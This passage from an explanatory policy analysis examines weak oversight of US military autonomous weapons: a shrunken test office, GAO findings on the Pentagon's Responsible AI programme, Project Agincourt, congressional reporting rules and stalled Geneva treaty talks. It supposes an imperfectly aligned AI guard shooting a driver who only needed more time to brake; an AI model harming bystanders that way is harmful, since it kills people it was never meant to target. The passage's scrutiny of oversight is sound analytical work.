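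A Pentagon official told reporters that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing the present and the doctrine describes a possible future, so both accounts can be true. The doctrine does not authorise an armed trial, but officers who read it would reasonably expect their superiors to want one.

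### Fewer people to check the tests

The quality of an approval depends on the people who examine the evidence. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and end its contractor support, saying it duplicated work done elsewhere. The office approves test plans and, under the directive, sets standards for collecting data on autonomous weapons after they are fielded. If some of its work was redundant, losing half the staff may have done less harm than it appears to. But a checkpoint trial would need somebody to examine thousands of encounters, and the smaller staff has less time for that.

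In October 2026, the congressional watchdog GAO found further problems in *Artificial Intelligence*, its review of "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's programme for making its AI safe and trustworthy. The department reported 378 uses of AI at the time. The division in charge of the programme had filled three of its ten posts by February. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the programme's 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April. The council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because its organisers were writing guidance on generative AI.

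The senior officials who review autonomous weapons must verify that those with AI follow the Responsible AI plan. They would therefore check the guard against a plan of which the Pentagon had completed only slightly more than half.

GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, some of which identify targets. Six had identified risks in using their systems in the field. Four said that their projects' requirements were not aligned with the programme's principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are across the Pentagon, and some were at an early stage. Careful developers should also be finding risks. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, since many of the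 guard's rare errors would appear only in service.

The Pentagon agreed to GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the shortage of staff. It had not carried them out by 22 October, KJZZ reports. Officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the empty posts during a reorganisation. Hegseth had set the priorities in January, when he said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment could lead the guard to shoot at a driver who only needed another second to brake, though Hegseth may be right about software that sorts satellite pictures.

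### Testing and deployment under one roof

New organisations could bring the people who test autonomous weapons closer to those who want to use them. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth started Project Agincourt to prepare a command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. It will try out a buying process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists a joint task force that handles operational testing, training and deployment.

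Soldiers who test a weapon they will depend on have a strong reason to find out whether it works, and they can tell engineers about faults within hours. They have less reason to find out whether it endangers strangers, especially if a poor result would delay a weapon they want.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would create a similar command with its own authority to run operational tests. The House version has no such provision. The operational test office would presumably still oversee the largest programmes, but a batch of 200 cheap guards might be too small for its review.

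The Senate draft also contains rules on testing autonomous weapons and reporting incidents. Reporting could matter more to bystanders than another internal approval, because Congress could learn about a wrongful shooting without relying on journalists to uncover it. Reporting would help most if it covered near misses and incidents during trials, since a trial with a disabled gun would otherwise have nothing to report. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it is uncertain whether the provisions will pass Congress. The House version is less detailed and would mostly require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive.

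Congress had apparently not settled the bill, including its rules on reporting the weapons' mistakes, by early December. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the Pentagon was already planning to name a leader by early January for the new command that would use the weapons.

### The talks in Geneva

International rules could in theory protect people on the market road from every country's trials. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The UN Secretary-General wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Instead, the November review conference in Geneva gave government experts two more years to draft an instrument and left open whether it will be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of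 binding treaty* (2026).

Nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty soon. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and any member can block a proposal because the convention works by consensus. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a significant achievement because a binding instrument remains possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier. Those states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without the opponents, but it would not bind the countries that develop many of the most advanced weapons.

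The content of an agreement would matter as much as its legal force. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people. A ban on weapons that directly target people would rule out the armed guard, so there would be no reason to hold an armed trial. An agreement that only required human control would leave states to decide whether a soldier beside an off switch counts as human control.

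Even a strong protocol might not cover the trial. The convention applies to armed conflict and excludes riots and isolated acts of violence, so it might not apply to a trial in a peaceful market town or to a domestic police force. Its protocol on blinding lasers bans using and transferring them but does not mention testing. Negotiators would need to cover trials among the public explicitly, or a state could keep calling its use of a weapon a test.

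### Who protects whom

The protections are strongest for people with a formal role in the trial. Most others depend on officials who must take them into account but don't have to consult them.

| People | Who protects them | Where nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Commanders and safety officers, under weapon safety rules and the army's duties to its own people | No required review considers what a wrongful shot would do to the soldier who released it |
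| Research subjects | An ethics review committee; 10 U.S.C. 980 also bars Pentagon funding for experiments on people without their advance consent | Once an official decides that the trial is an operational activity and not research, the committee has no role |
| Bystanders | Senior officials, who check before development that the design accounts for risks to "non-targets" | Nobody speaks for them or can refuse on their behalf, and nobody has to set a limit on the risk to them in a trial |
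| Targets | Weapons lawyers and commanders, under the laws of war or the stricter standard for policing | A driver whom the guard wrongly targets has no advocate before the trial, and her family may find no court willing to hear the case afterwards |
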